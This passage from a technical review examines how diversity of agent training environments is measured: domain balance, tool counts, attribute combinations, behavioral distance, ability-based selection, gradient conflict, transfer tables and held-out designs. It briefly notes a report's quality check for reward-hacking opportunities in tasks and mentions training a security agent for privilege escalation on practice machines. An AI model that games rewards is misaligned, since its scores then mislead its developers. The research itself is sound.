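TMax has the best balance and the highest score. SWE-Smith, a collection of bug-fixing tasks, scored only 2.3 points lower, although 95% of its tasks are in software engineering, the equivalent of covering about 1.3 domains out of nine. The standard error of that difference is also about 2.3 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The errors in the table come from three test runs per model and don't include the variation in scores from repeating the training.

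TerminalTraj is more balanced than SWE-Smith on both lists, yet training on it lowered the score by 4.6 points, about twice the standard error. On Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier benchmark, the same model improved from 49.4% to 52.5%. Across the six collections, the rank correlation between domain balance and the Terminal-Bench 2.1 score is only 0.31, and it falls to −0.2 without TMax. The correlation for skill balance is 0.09 across all six. Six collections are too few to rule out a relationship, but these results offer little support for one.

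The collections also differ in difficulty and attempt length, which could hide an effect of balance. Gemini 3 Flash solves nearly all of Endless Terminals but less than half of CLI-Gym, and its average attempt takes 15 turns in TerminalTraj and 44 in CLI-Gym. Size probably matters less than it appears to in the table, because each run made up to 500 updates with eight tasks in each. A full run would cover at most 7% of SWE-Smith's tasks but use each CLI-Gym task more than twice on average.

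Verifiers may matter more than the number of skills, domains and tools. Ivison and colleagues say they were the first to use TermiGen and TerminalTraj openly for reinforcement learning, and these two collections gave the worst results. The team also repaired weak verifiers in TMax and dropped the tasks it couldn't repair, without changing the nine axes. This raised the Terminal-Bench Lite score from 59.8% to 65.6%.

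Yao, Pang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of balance by training agents on filtered TMax environments from different numbers of subject areas. Training in only four of the eight areas, which would halve the balance if the areas were equally large, barely changed the agents' results on held-out tasks. Training in two lowered the results more, but that set also had far fewer environments. A cleaner test would draw sets of equal size and difficulty from one collection and change only the share of each domain.

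### Counting tools and their combinations

Developers of tool-using agents often count tools as well as domains. The count depends on whether it includes tools that agents had but never called. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) describes a dataset of 30,395 trajectories in which agents had access to tools with 4,672 different names but called only 2,260 of them. Some names appear in more than one of the dataset's sources, so adding up the counts for each source would overstate the total.

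A large set of tools can also consist mostly of lookups. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) sorts tools by whether they read, write or process data. Read tools made up more than 75% of the tools in existing datasets, and more than 90% in some. At the customer-service desk from τ-bench, by comparison, seven of the 15 tools can change the database. An agent trained on 1,000 tools, 900 of which only retrieve information, gets little practice at actions that are hard to undo. The paper attributes the imbalance partly to language models, which tend to write common retrieval functions when unconstrained. A list of domains would not reveal the imbalance, because a model can write mostly lookups for every domain.

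The order of tool calls matters too. *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit for testing agents with simulated users, measures both how evenly an agent uses its tools and how predictable the next call is. Suppose an agent always looks up the customer, then looks up the order, and then issues a refund. It uses the three tools equally often, so the entropy of tool use is at its maximum. But each tool always leads to the same next one, so the entropy of the transitions is zero.

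Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026), in *SynAE*, apply the same kind of accounting to combinations of attributes. Their framework evaluates synthetic test data for tool-calling agents, and they didn't train agents on the data. A user of the framework chooses the attributes, such as the city and the type of attraction in a set of travel requests, and a person or a language model labels each example. Attribute diversity is then

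$$\text{AD} = -\sum_{i=1}^{C} p_i \ln p_i$$

where $C$ is the number of possible combinations and $p_i$ is the share of examples with combination $i$. Its maximum is $\ln C$. Computing $\exp(\text{AD})/C$ gives the balance score for combinations instead of single categories.

Counting combinations can reveal gaps that separate lists don't show. Suppose 100 desks are split evenly between retail and airlines, and also evenly between honest and dishonest customers. Both lists have a balance of 1. But if all the dishonest customers are at airline desks, only two of the four combinations occur, so attribute diversity is $\ln 2$ and the balance of the combinations is 0.5. An agent trained on these desks could learn to check customers' claims only at airlines.

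*Tev* (Hu, Pramanick et al., 2026) calls this problem template locking. It labels its 1,170 terminal environments on 19 axes and requires every valid pair of values from any two axes to occur in at least one environment. If desk type and customer honesty were two of the axes, at least one retail desk would need a dishonest customer. One such desk might be too few to change what the agent learns. The rule also doesn't require combinations of three values, and it wouldn't help if nobody had included honesty as an axis.

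### What developers report

Developers' technical reports count different things. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) counts environments. An agent built 1,827 of them for general tasks and wrote a separate set of tools for each. The report describes its coding and search environments separately. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, counts tasks by type of agent, including 150,000 for search and 50,000 for general tool use, and marks which environments are real and which are synthetic. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) counts domains. Its pipeline builds graphs of related tools in more than 20 domains and makes a tool less likely to appear again after its first use in a task.

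These numbers cannot be converted into one another. Among research datasets, the choice of unit can change which one looks larger. *EnvSched* lists 85 environments and 953 tasks for *EnvFactory*, and 191 environments and about 7,000 tasks for EnvScaler. The largest training run in *Agent World Model* used 526 environments but fewer than half as many tasks as EnvScaler has.

The number of environments also depends on how developers count variants. *MintAct* (2026), which describes a multimodal agent for phones and desktop computers, reports about 16,300 tasks in 3,348 "forked" environments. If a fork is a modified copy, as the word suggests, there are probably far fewer than 3,348 distinct sets of rules.

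Domain counts are just as flexible. *Agent-World* sorts its environments with a three-level taxonomy that has 20 labels at the top, 50 in the middle and more than 2,000 at the bottom, so a developer could describe the same collection as covering 20 domains or more than 2,000. The bottom level has more labels than the largest training run had environments.

These totals leave out most of what readers need to judge variety, such as how much training each category received, how many tools do the same job and how often the rules differ. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives more detail about quality control. Several agents attempt each task, and another inspects their attempts for errors and opportunities for reward hacking. But the report evaluates task quality only by difficulty and correctness, not by variety.

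### Labels and names

People can count very different numbers of domains in the same collection. Ivison and colleagues use nine domains for TMax, while Hu and colleagues count only three in an earlier release. A longer list of software engineering categories would probably raise SWE-Smith's balance and lower TMax's.

Even with a fixed list of labels, many tasks could fit more than one. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists the official categories of 20 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. One task that involves building software is labeled debugging, and another is labeled software engineering. Four of the 20 tasks are labeled debugging, but *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports only three debugging tasks in the whole benchmark of 89.

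TMax's language-model labels have a further problem, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote tasks to fit the nine domains and later labeled them with the same nine. A score of 0.997 therefore shows mainly that the model recognized the categories it had written for, while tasks from other collections were labeled from a list that their developers never used.

Counts of names can also treat identical tools as different. Wang and colleagues measure the similarity of two sequences of tool calls as

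$$1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer sequence}}$$

where the edit distance is the number of calls that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. Suppose one desk's tools are "get_user", "get_order" and "return_items", while another desk calls the same three functions "find_client", "find_purchase" and "send_back". An agent that handles a return in the same way at both desks produces sequences with a similarity of zero. Domain labels have the same weakness, since a shop and a hospital can have different labels but identical rules for appointments and refunds. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* likewise argues that tool categories and domain sources mostly capture surface variety, and may not reflect the abilities that a model learns.

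### Where TMax's lists come from

TMax's first three axes (domains, skill types and primitive skills) come from Pi and colleagues, who trained terminal agents by supervised fine-tuning. They write that they curated the list of skills and defined nine domains, but don't say what they based either on.

Terminal-Bench probably influenced the choice of domains. The nine domains in the appendix, which TMax uses, all have the same names as categories in Pi and colleagues' breakdown of Terminal-Bench 2.0 results. One is data querying, which has only one task in the benchmark. Someone writing a list independently would be unlikely to separate it from both data processing and data science. Pi and colleagues also used Terminal-Bench's task format and made it their main test. The evidence isn't conclusive, because most of the names are common computing terms, and the main text of the paper lists dependency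 management where the appendix has system administration. There is no comparable evidence for the skills within each domain.

Terminal-Bench clearly mattered to TMax's developers as well, since Ivison and colleagues criticize earlier datasets for covering both the benchmark and real-world tasks poorly. They found no 13-word sequence that appears in both TMax's task descriptions and the benchmark's, but a check for copied text can't detect a shared list of categories.

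Hu and colleagues say they took their seven domains from the computing and mathematics part of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. They then tested their agents on that part. The share of tasks that their 27-billion-parameter model solved at least once in five attempts rose from 17% to 28%. This gain shows that the training worked for the kinds of tasks it targeted, but it is weaker evidence of generalization than a gain on a benchmark whose categories they had not seen. Copying a benchmark's categories can also reproduce its omissions. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that the tasks in terminal benchmarks often differ from developers' real work.

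Pi and colleagues' results by category suggest that agents also improve outside the shared list, which would be most worrying if they improved only in the categories on it. The nine matching categories contain 68 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. Weighted by the number of tasks, Pi and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model gained 23.8 points in the matching categories and 24.8 points in the others, which include machine learning, games and seven tasks with no known category. Without those seven, the gain in the other categories was 24.3 points. All these tasks share a format and a harness, however, so the model may have improved mainly at working in that setup.

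TMax's results on other benchmarks support the same conclusion. With the same harness as in training, the 9-billion-parameter model's score rose from 46.2% to 55.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, and from 72.2% to 93.3% on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Mathematics isn't one of TMax's nine domains. Ivison and colleagues found that the trained model had learned to use the terminal to help with geometry problems, a skill that a count of domains would not have predicted.

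## Measuring variety by behavior, rules and transfer

Embedding scores and category labels usually depend on how a developer wrote or described an environment. Other measures compare what an agent observes when it acts, which abilities it uses, or how much its performance in one environment improves after training in another.

### Probing two environments for differences

The behavioral distance that Zhang and colleagues propose compares the records an agent would collect in two environments. The record of step $t$ is $z_t = (o_t, a_t, y_t)$, an observation, an action and a feedback signal. For environments $E$ and $E'$, a number of steps $H$ and a set $\Pi$ of probing policies, the distance is

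$$d_{\text{beh}}(E, E'; H, \Pi) = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi} D\big(P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E),\; P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E')\big)$$

Here $D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and the supremum picks out the policy that makes them differ most.

Suppose two customer-service desks are identical except that the second holds refunds above $500 for a supervisor. We can compare a policy's interactions at the two desks by total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. A policy that only looks up orders gets the same records at both desks, so its distance is 0. A policy that acts at random might request a large refund in 3% of conversations, for a distance of 0.03. A policy that always requests one has a distance of 1. The behavioral distance is the largest value across all policies, so here it is 1. It shows whether an agent could discover a difference, but not how often the difference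 matters in ordinary work.

If the distance is zero, the two environments are the same to the agent under those probes, even if their code is very different. The distance would therefore reveal duplicates that an embedding of the source code might miss.

Computing the distance is hard. Finding the best probe for a pair of environments is a search problem, much like training an agent to tell the two apart, and 1,000 environments form 499,500 pairs. A developer who tries only a few probes gets a lower bound on the distance. The records are also long, and 20 calls with 15 tools to choose from allow about $3 \times 10^{23}$ sequences of tools, before counting the contents of each call.

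A probe must also be able to act in both environments, so its actions need translating if the environments name their tools differently. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) describes older measures called bisimulation metrics, which compare states by the rewards and later states they lead to. These have the same problem, because they require both environments to have identical action sets. They also require comparing every state in one environment with every state in the other. Even if each of the shop's 1,000 orders could only be open or returned, its database would have $2^{1000}$ states, which is too many to compare.

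The most awkward problem is that the observations still depend on wording. A pet shop and a garden shop with the same rules return different text to almost any probe, so a distance computed on raw text would be close to its maximum. To treat them as one environment, $D$ would have to ignore product names but still register a changed refund rule, and someone would have to decide which differences count. For practical reports, Zhang and colleagues suggest simpler statistics, such as the length of the shortest solution, the number of effective actions at each step and the delay before feedback. These measure complexity, but two environments with different rules can match on all of them.

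Environments can also be compared by how well agents do in them. *Structural Similarity for Improved Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes such performance-based measures from model-based ones, which compare the rules directly. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a method that invents obstacle courses while training agents on them, runs all its current and archived agents on each course and ranks them by score. Two courses are far apart if the agents' rankings on them differ. The measure needs no information about the rules, but it needs agents with different strengths. Language models of different sizes would probably rank in much the same order in most customer-service environments, so the measure would treat those environments as similar even if their refund policies differed.

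### AutoEnv: rules apart from presentation

Keeping rules and wording separate while building an environment is easier than separating them afterward. *AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) builds each environment in three layers of code. The first defines the states, transitions and rewards, the second determines what the agent can observe, and the third turns those observations into text or images. A developer can replace the third layer to present the same rules in different text or images, or change a rule and keep the presentation.

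Coding agents wrote environments for 100 themes, at an average cost of $4.12 each. Automatic checks rejected 35. One check compared the scores of a weak and a strong model. The team reasoned that if the weak model consistently scored higher, the rewards were probably close to random. From the other 65 environments, the team picked 36 with varied rewards, observations and wording. These 36 have 358 levels in total.

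Eight of the 36 environments use deliberately misleading wording, so that poison restores health and water reduces it. Models scored higher in these eight (40.7% on average, against 34.9% in the rest), probably because they happened to be simpler. Reversing only the wording in environments that had ordinary wording reduced performance by 68.8%. Changing the wording can therefore matter a great deal to a language model, which uses the meanings of words to guess the rules. Renaming the products in a shop doesn't undermine those guesses the way calling a poison a medicine does.

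Zhang, Peng and colleagues then tested methods for improving an agent in each environment. Most used a second model to read the agent's past attempts and rewrite its prompt or code, instead of using reinforcement learning. Across all 36 environments, Gemini-2.5-Flash averaged 39.41% without any learning, 42.40% with the best single method, and 47.75% with whichever of four methods worked best in each environment.

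The gap of 5.35 points may be a sign of structural variety, because the same method should be about the best everywhere if the 36 environments were one set of rules with different stories. But choosing the best of four results for each environment afterward raises the average even if the methods are equally good. If each result had a random error of 5 points, the best of four would be about 5 points above their average by luck. Each environment has only about ten levels, so the random error could be large.

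The team also concludes that a fixed method helps less as environments become more varied. One supporting graph sorts the environments from largest gain to smallest and plots the average gain as more are included, so it would slope downward for any method. Better evidence is that the best method gained about 8 points on six of the environments and only 3 on all 36, although the two tests used different models.

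### Choosing environments by the abilities they use

*Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* also trains agents on the environments that its measure selects. The agents are vision-language models, which take images as well as text, so the results are about multimodal games and puzzles. The pool of 200 environments draws on two earlier suites, *Gym-V* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), whose 179 environments range from graph problems to board games and grid worlds, and *VisGym* (2026), which has 17 environments.

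The team first built an ability profile for each environment from 40 trajectories. Qwen3-VL-4B, the smaller of the two models in the main experiments, produced 20, and the stronger Gemini-3-Flash produced the other 20, so that the set included both failures and successes. GPT-5 divided each trajectory into abilities, such as "identifying the target position", and merged labels that meant the same thing. The team dropped abilities with frequencies below 10%, and GPT-5 sorted the rest into core abilities, such as path planning, and soft ones, such as formatting the answer. Each profile records these abilities, how often each occurs and which ones follow which. The 200 profiles contain 72 core abilities in total.

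The selection starts with an empty set $S$ and repeatedly adds the environment $e$ with the highest value of

$$\text{Gain}(e \mid S) = \text{NewCoverage}(e, S) - \text{Redundancy}(e, S) - \text{Conflict}(e, S)$$

New coverage is the total weight of the abilities in $e$ that no selected environment has, with core abilities weighted more heavily. Redundancy is the similarity between the profile of $e$ and the closest profile already in $S$. Conflict measures whether training on $e$ would push the model's parameters in the opposite direction from training on a selected environment.

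For example, suppose each core ability has a weight of 1. A maze that adds one new core ability but has a similarity of 0.9 to a maze already in the set gains 0.1. A card game that adds two, with a similarity of 0.4 and a conflict of 0.3, gains 1.3, so it is added first. The process stops when the set covers all 72 core abilities, which took 30 environments.

The team compared this set with several others by training Qwen3-VL-4B on each and testing it on 30 held-out environments, 20 single-turn and 10 multi-turn.

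| Training set | Environments | Single-turn score | Multi-turn score | Relative gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 13.8 | 9.5 | – |
| Random choice | 30 | 17.9 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| All available | 170 | 17.6 | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| Description embeddings | 30 | 16.3 | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| Code embeddings | 30 | 18.6 | 9.9 | 19.5 |
| Ability profiles, full rule | 30 | 21.0 | 12.2 | 40.3 |
| Full rule without redundancy | 41 | 18.6 | 11.0 | 25.3 |
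| Full rule without conflict | 34 | 18.5 | 6.8 | 2.8 |

The relative gain averages the percentage changes in the two scores, which can hide large changes in opposite directions. Random choice raised the single-turn score by 30% and lowered the multi-turn score by 25%, so its changes nearly cancel. Weighting the two groups by their number of environments would put random choice at about 11% and description embeddings at about 8%, reversing their order. The full rule would still lead, with 44%. Its advantage over code embeddings is a little over 2 points on each score.

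For both embedding methods, the team started with the environment nearest the center of the pool and kept adding the one furthest from those already chosen. Code embeddings probably did better than description embeddings because code contains the rules. But the selection procedure favors outliers, so the comparison tests that procedure as well as the measure of variety.

Without the conflict term, the rule still covers all 72 core abilities and avoids similar profiles, but its gain is no better than that of description embeddings and well below that of code embeddings. Ability profiles alone therefore don't explain the 40.3%. A fairer comparison would add the same conflict penalty to the code embeddings.

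The chosen set also produced larger gains than the random set in models that weren't used to select it. Qwen3-VL-8B had a relative gain of 47.1% with the chosen set and 6.2% with the random set. InternVL3-8B, from a different model family, scored 18.3 on single-turn environments and 11.8 on multi-turn ones after training on the chosen set, compared with 13.4 and 8.4 after training on the random set. However, these runs reuse the same two sets, so they don't show how much the results would vary between random draws.

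Difficulty also affects the gains. In another experiment, the team gave the model text descriptions of the images and gradually withdrew them while making the problems larger. This raised the relative gain of the selected set from 40.3% to 68.5%, and that of the random set from 2.2% to 15.1%.

### Gradient conflict

The conflict term compares the gradients of two environments. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the expected reward in environment $i$, a small training step of size $\eta$ along it changes the expected reward in environment $j$ by about

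$$\eta\, g_i \cdot g_j = \eta\, \|g_i\|\, \|g_j\| \cos(g_i, g_j)$$

If the cosine is negative, improving in one environment makes the model slightly worse in the other. A candidate's penalty is the size of its most negative cosine with any selected environment, or zero if none is negative. G-Vendi uses the same dot product to count similar examples rather than to avoid opposing ones.

Measuring this took 16 attempts at each of 100 problems per environment, or 320,000 attempts for 200 environments. The result is also specific to one model at one point in training, because gradients change as training proceeds.

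To test whether images cause the conflict, the team built text versions of six environments with the same logic. It trained a separate specialist model on each environment and one mixed model on all six. With text, the mixed model's average accuracy was 69.5%, slightly below the specialists' 70.4%. With images, the mixed model averaged 43.2% and the specialists 48.4%, and several gradient pairs were strongly negative.

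Nearly half of that gap comes from one environment, a small Sudoku. The mixed model was trained on the same total number of samples as each specialist, so it got only a sixth as many from each environment. It still did far better than the untrained model, which averaged 22.1% with images. The experiment is evidence that vision makes joint training harder, but the paper's term for this gap, "negative transfer", overstates the harm.

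Evidence from text models is mixed. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, science, logic and coding. After reinforcement learning, the weight changes for different subjects were almost perpendicular, with cosines of around 0.00001, while after supervised fine-tuning the cosines were at least 0.1 in absolute value. But *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that chat and mathematics gradients often conflict when one text model is trained on both with reinforcement learning.

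Over a whole training run on one subject, a model can evidently learn something useful for another, even when the cosine between the two subjects' weight changes is near zero. In Zhu and colleagues' study, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the science score from 34.9% to 42.5%, and training on logic raised it to 41.0%.

### When more environments lowered the scores

In the first scaling experiment of *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, every run had the same number of training samples, so runs with more environments had fewer samples from each. A second version of the experiment used 256 samples per environment. Success in held-out environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6% with 160, even though the total number of samples rose from 15,360 to 40,960. Success in the training environments peaked at 66.3% with 40 environments and fell to 42.1% with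 160.

Too little practice per environment can't explain this decline. But each set contained the one before it, so the experiment tested only one order of adding environments. The 100 environments added after the peak may have been unusually hard or in conflict with the rest, and another order might have moved or removed the peak. *RLVE* found steady gains up to 256 environments, but its problems were all text and became harder only as the model improved.

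The scores on this curve are also hard to reconcile with the other results, because 36.4% is far above both scores of the ability-selected set even though the paper describes the same 30 held-out environments throughout. The curve probably reflects a different scoring method or difficulty, so its shape is more informative than its absolute scores.

A second comparison used 256 samples per environment. Training on all 170 available environments gave scores of 20.5 on single-turn environments and 9.8 on multi-turn ones, while training on the selected 30 gave 21.0 and 12.2 with less than a fifth of the data. The single-turn gap was 0.5 points, down from 3.4 under the fixed budget. This suggests that more data nearly made up for poor selection on single-turn tasks, but not on multi-turn ones.

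### Near-twins in a transfer table

A transfer table shows how training in each environment changes the score in every other one. It is based on performance, so it doesn't require comparing rules or wording. The table below gives accuracy in four of the six text environments from the mixing experiment.

| Training environment | Matrix rotation (%) | Spiral matrix (%) | Counting rectangles (%) | Tic-tac-toe questions (%) |
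|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 76.2 | 11.0 | 47.6 |
| Matrix rotation | 92.0 | 93.0 | 21.0 | 43.5 |
| Spiral matrix | 92.8 | 93.7 | 19.8 | 42.1 |
| Counting rectangles | 77.1 | 79.6 | 61.0 | 42.1 |
| Tic-tac-toe questions | 75.7 | 82.2 | 13.5 | 55.8 |

Training on matrix rotation raised accuracy on the spiral task from 76.2% to 93.0%. Training on the spiral task itself raised it to 93.7%, so training on matrix rotation gave 96% of the gain from direct training. The transfer works equally well in the other direction. In the image versions, accuracy on each task rose slightly more after training on the other task than after training on the task itself, though with 100 test problems a difference of 2 points could easily be chance.

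The rotation and spiral tasks count as two environments, but for training purposes they are practically one. If a developer trained an agent on the rotation task and held out the spiral task for testing, the test score would mostly measure what the agent had learned about rotation.

Environments from different research groups can be very similar. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a 4-billion-parameter text model in six negotiation environments. Two of them, Craigslist and Marketplace, come from different groups and have different interfaces, but both involve haggling over the price of an item. Training on Craigslist raised the Marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, and training on Marketplace raised the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.502. These were the two largest gains between environments, although direct training did better,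 scoring 0.838 on Marketplace and 0.583 on Craigslist. Both models had begun with supervised fine-tuning, which may account for part of the transfer.

Training in one environment sometimes lowered scores in another. Training on Calendar, where the agent negotiates a meeting time, lowered the Craigslist score to 0.167 and the score in a job negotiation from 0.479 to 0.311. Hua and colleagues used these results to choose the order in which to train one model in all six environments. Their order gave an average score of 0.627, compared with about 0.58 for a random order and 0.562 for one meant to be bad. They ran each order only once, so this is only early evidence that a transfer table can help a developer plan training.

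Category labels are often a poor guide to how well training transfers between tasks. Meng and colleagues trained models on one category of visual puzzles at a time and tested them on held-out puzzles from six categories. Training on algorithmic puzzles raised the algorithmic score by 0.9 points, while training on logic puzzles raised it by 2.3. For text-based tasks, *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that training a 3-billion-parameter model on games improved its algebra score by 21.8%.

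Transfer is also asymmetric, so it can't serve directly as a distance. In Meng and colleagues' games, training on Minesweeper raised the score in FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes, by 45.0 points, while training on FrozenLake raised the Minesweeper score by only 6.5 points. Any single number for how different the two games are would leave out this difference between the two directions.

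The main drawback is the amount of training it requires. A full table for 200 environments would take 200 training runs, or about 25 million attempts if each run used the 7,680 samples and 16 attempts per sample of the fixed-budget experiments.

### Applying the test to the study's own held-out set

*Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* draws its 30 held-out environments at random from a pool of 200, so twins can be split between training and testing. If a held-out environment has one twin in the pool, there is an 85% chance (170 in 199) that the twin is among the 170 environments left for training. The number of twins in the pool is unknown, but close relatives are likely. The 30 selected environments include three in which the agent finds its way through rooms or past lava to a goal in first-person view, and *Gym-V* has 30 environments for navigation and moving objects.

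Twins probably make the held-out scores overstate how well agents perform in truly new environments. They are a less convincing explanation for the ability-selected set's lead, because the run on all 170 environments included every available twin and still did worse. Assigning each family of environments entirely to either the training set or the held-out set would show how large the effect is.

The selection also used some information about the held-out environments. No model trained on them, but the team profiled all 200 environments, including the 30 it held out, and derived the 72 core abilities from the full pool. The rule kept adding environments until every core ability was covered, so the selected set includes all the core abilities identified in the held-out environments. The test therefore measures whether an agent can use familiar abilities in an unfamiliar environment. It can't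 show how well the agent would do in an environment that requires an ability missing from training.

This leak probably had little effect on the ranking. Since the training environments contain all 72 abilities, a list made without the held-out profiles would likely have been almost the same. The version without the conflict penalty used the same list and also had full coverage, but it gained only 2.8%. Repeating the experiment without the leak would still be easy, since it only requires setting the 30 environments aside before building any profiles.

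The gains nearly disappear outside the pool. Training on the selected environments raised Qwen3-VL-4B's scores on three general benchmarks of questions about images by an average of 1.2%, and the larger Qwen model gained 0.2%. The team included these benchmarks mainly to check that training did no harm. They don't test action over many steps, so they don't show whether choosing environments by ability would help agents in interactive environments from another source.

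## How studies hold environments out, and what each design can show

The table lists five common ways to separate training from testing, from least to most strict. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* used one of them, a random draw from one pool, to pick its 30 held-out environments.

| Design | What test environments still share with training | What a good score shows the agent can handle |
|---|---|---|
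| New random seeds | Rules, range of values, generator | More output from the same generator |
| Disjoint parameter values | Rules, generator | New values in familiar kinds of environment |
| Random draw from a pool | Authors, tools, often close relatives | Other environments the same team would add to the pool |
| Whole family left out | Authors, tools, conventions | A new kind of environment from the same team |
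| Benchmark written by others | Anything the two teams have in common | Environments like those in the benchmark |

The order is approximate, because testing on a random sample from a pool full of near-duplicate environments can be easier than testing on new parameter values from a varied generator.

### New seeds and new values

CoinRun is the clearest example of testing on new seeds, because its training and test levels came from the same generator and differed only in their random seeds. A high score on the test levels shows that an agent didn't just memorize the training layouts, but not that it would still go for the coin if the coin were put somewhere new.

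A test is harder when details such as passwords and filenames don't repeat between the training and held-out environments. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to gain administrator rights on a Linux practice machine, a standard exercise in security testing. Their generator covers ten families of weakness. In one family, the weakness involves a particular program, and the training machines use 24 such programs while the held-out machines use three others. Passwords, usernames and filenames also come from separate lists, and an audit found no overlap. An agent can't pass this test by repeating a memorized password or filename, but it can still rely on the weakness being one of ten familiar kinds.

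The final test was a separate benchmark of 12 scenarios. Ten belong to families that the generator covers, one has no direct counterpart in training, and one belongs to a family that the team deliberately withheld. The finished agent succeeded in 93.3% of runs, and all its failures were in the withheld family. With ten runs per scenario, that means it succeeded in all 110 runs on the other 11 scenarios but in only two of ten on the withheld one. A single withheld scenario can't show how the agent would do in new families generally, but this result does show that success on the other 11 isn't enough to predict it.

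### Random draws, and a lesson from ecology

*RLVE* randomly set aside 50 of its 400 environments. Testing an agent on these is a good way to estimate how it would do on the next environment that the same team writes in the same way, but not how it would do on environments in general.

Ecologists make a similar mistake when they test models on data with hidden groups. In *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) used satellite tracking to model which places 43 elk preferred. When they split the location records at random, every elk appeared in both training and test data, and the model seemed outstanding. Performance was notably lower and varied more when they kept all of an elk's records on one side of the split. It fell no further when they also separated elk whose home ranges overlapped, so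 the individual animal was the right unit to hold out for these data.

Roberts and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they could measure the true error, since a lower score isn't necessarily a more accurate one. They fitted models to 100 artificial landscapes and tested each model on the other 99. Random splits within a landscape underestimated the error, while holding out large blocks of land gave estimates much closer to the true value.

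Holding out whole blocks can also make a test too hard. Suppose only the banking desks in a suite require the agent to verify a customer's identity. Leaving out every banking desk tests whether the agent can work out a procedure it has never practiced. If a developer plans to train on banking desks before release, the score would poorly predict the released agent's performance. Roberts and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the split to match how people will use the model.

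### Leaving out a whole family

Leave-one-group-out testing trains a model on every group of environments except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for other groups. An earlier version comes from instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on many tasks phrased as instructions. When Google tested its FLAN model in 2021, it held out whole clusters of tasks, so the model tested on natural language inference had been fine-tuned without any inference datasets.

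*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied the design to ten groups of text games and dialogues in which an agent must gather information. Its method, PAPRIKA, fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on its own successful attempts and then trains it to prefer better attempts over worse ones. This is offline training on stored attempts, so the results are only indirect evidence about the reinforcement learning that most of these studies use.

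In the bandit game, the agent tries several options with uncertain payoffs and then picks the best. Training on the other nine groups raised its success rate from 42.25% to 62.25%, but the test set for the bandit group contains a single task, which limits how general the result is. In Mastermind, where the agent guesses a code and learns how close each guess was, the gain was minimal.

The result of such a test depends on where the developer draws the lines between groups. In two of the ten groups, twenty questions and "guess my city", the agent identifies a secret by asking questions, so leaving out one while training on the other is a fairly mild test. But related groups don't guarantee transfer. Wordle, like Mastermind, tells the player how close each guess was, yet training that included Wordle barely helped with Mastermind.

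*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) trains agents with reinforcement learning and tests two kinds of novelty separately. In one of its games, the agent guesses a series of numbers between 1 and 1,000. The answers all come from a small hidden set, such as 137 and 793, so an agent that notices the repetition can stop searching the whole range. A test can change the hidden pattern or switch to a different game, and the paper reports that training helped with both. However, all seven games build on one collection of text games, so even a test on a new game is a same-source test. *Connect the Dots* (2026) similarly separates results on harder versions of its training domains, such as larger maps, from results on unseen domains.

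*Paying Less Generalization Tax* trains in one environment and tests in all the others, partly because few public environments were available. This measures how much training in one environment helps in others. Leaving one group out is closer to the situation of a developer that has trained on all its environments and wants to know how its agent will do in a new one.

### Benchmarks written by others

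Ivison and colleagues trained on TMax and tested on Terminal-Bench, which another team wrote. Testing on an outside benchmark can show that training added little. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, their 9-billion-parameter model gained 9.1 points, but a stronger 27-billion-parameter model rose only from 43.6% to 43.9%, well within the margin of error.

Even a large gain on an outside benchmark is evidence about only one other team's choices. That team and the one that built the training environments may also use similar harnesses or write tasks with the same language model, and Terminal-Bench probably influenced TMax's list of domains. Several benchmarks from unrelated teams are therefore more informative than one large benchmark.

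### Checks for copied text

Developers often check whether test material has leaked into training by searching for shared word sequences. Ivison and colleagues flagged a training task if any sequence of 13 consecutive words in its description also appeared in a benchmark's task descriptions. They flagged none of TMax's tasks, and 0.5% of TerminalTraj's tasks for overlap with Terminal-Bench 2.0.

A small edit can defeat this check. A 20-word description contains eight overlapping 13-word sequences, all of which include the tenth word, so replacing that word removes every match. A task generator makes such replacements automatically when it fills in a template. Two tasks generated from "A customer named ___ wants to return the ___ from order ___" can differ only in the blanks and still share no 13-word sequence.

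A clean result therefore rules out word-for-word copying of the descriptions, but not a shared template. It also doesn't show whether the environments share rules, because the check doesn't cover their code or verifiers. For example, if every simulated customer is honest in both training and testing, the descriptions may not mention it.

Normann and colleagues listed the programs, passwords and file locations that each benchmark scenario depends on, kept them out of the generator where they could, and rejected any training example that contained one. This can catch a reworded task that still gives away the answer, but not a task that only shares a kind of weakness with the benchmark. The team chose its ten families to cover most of the kinds of weakness in the benchmark, so this overlap remains.

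### How many independent environments a test contains

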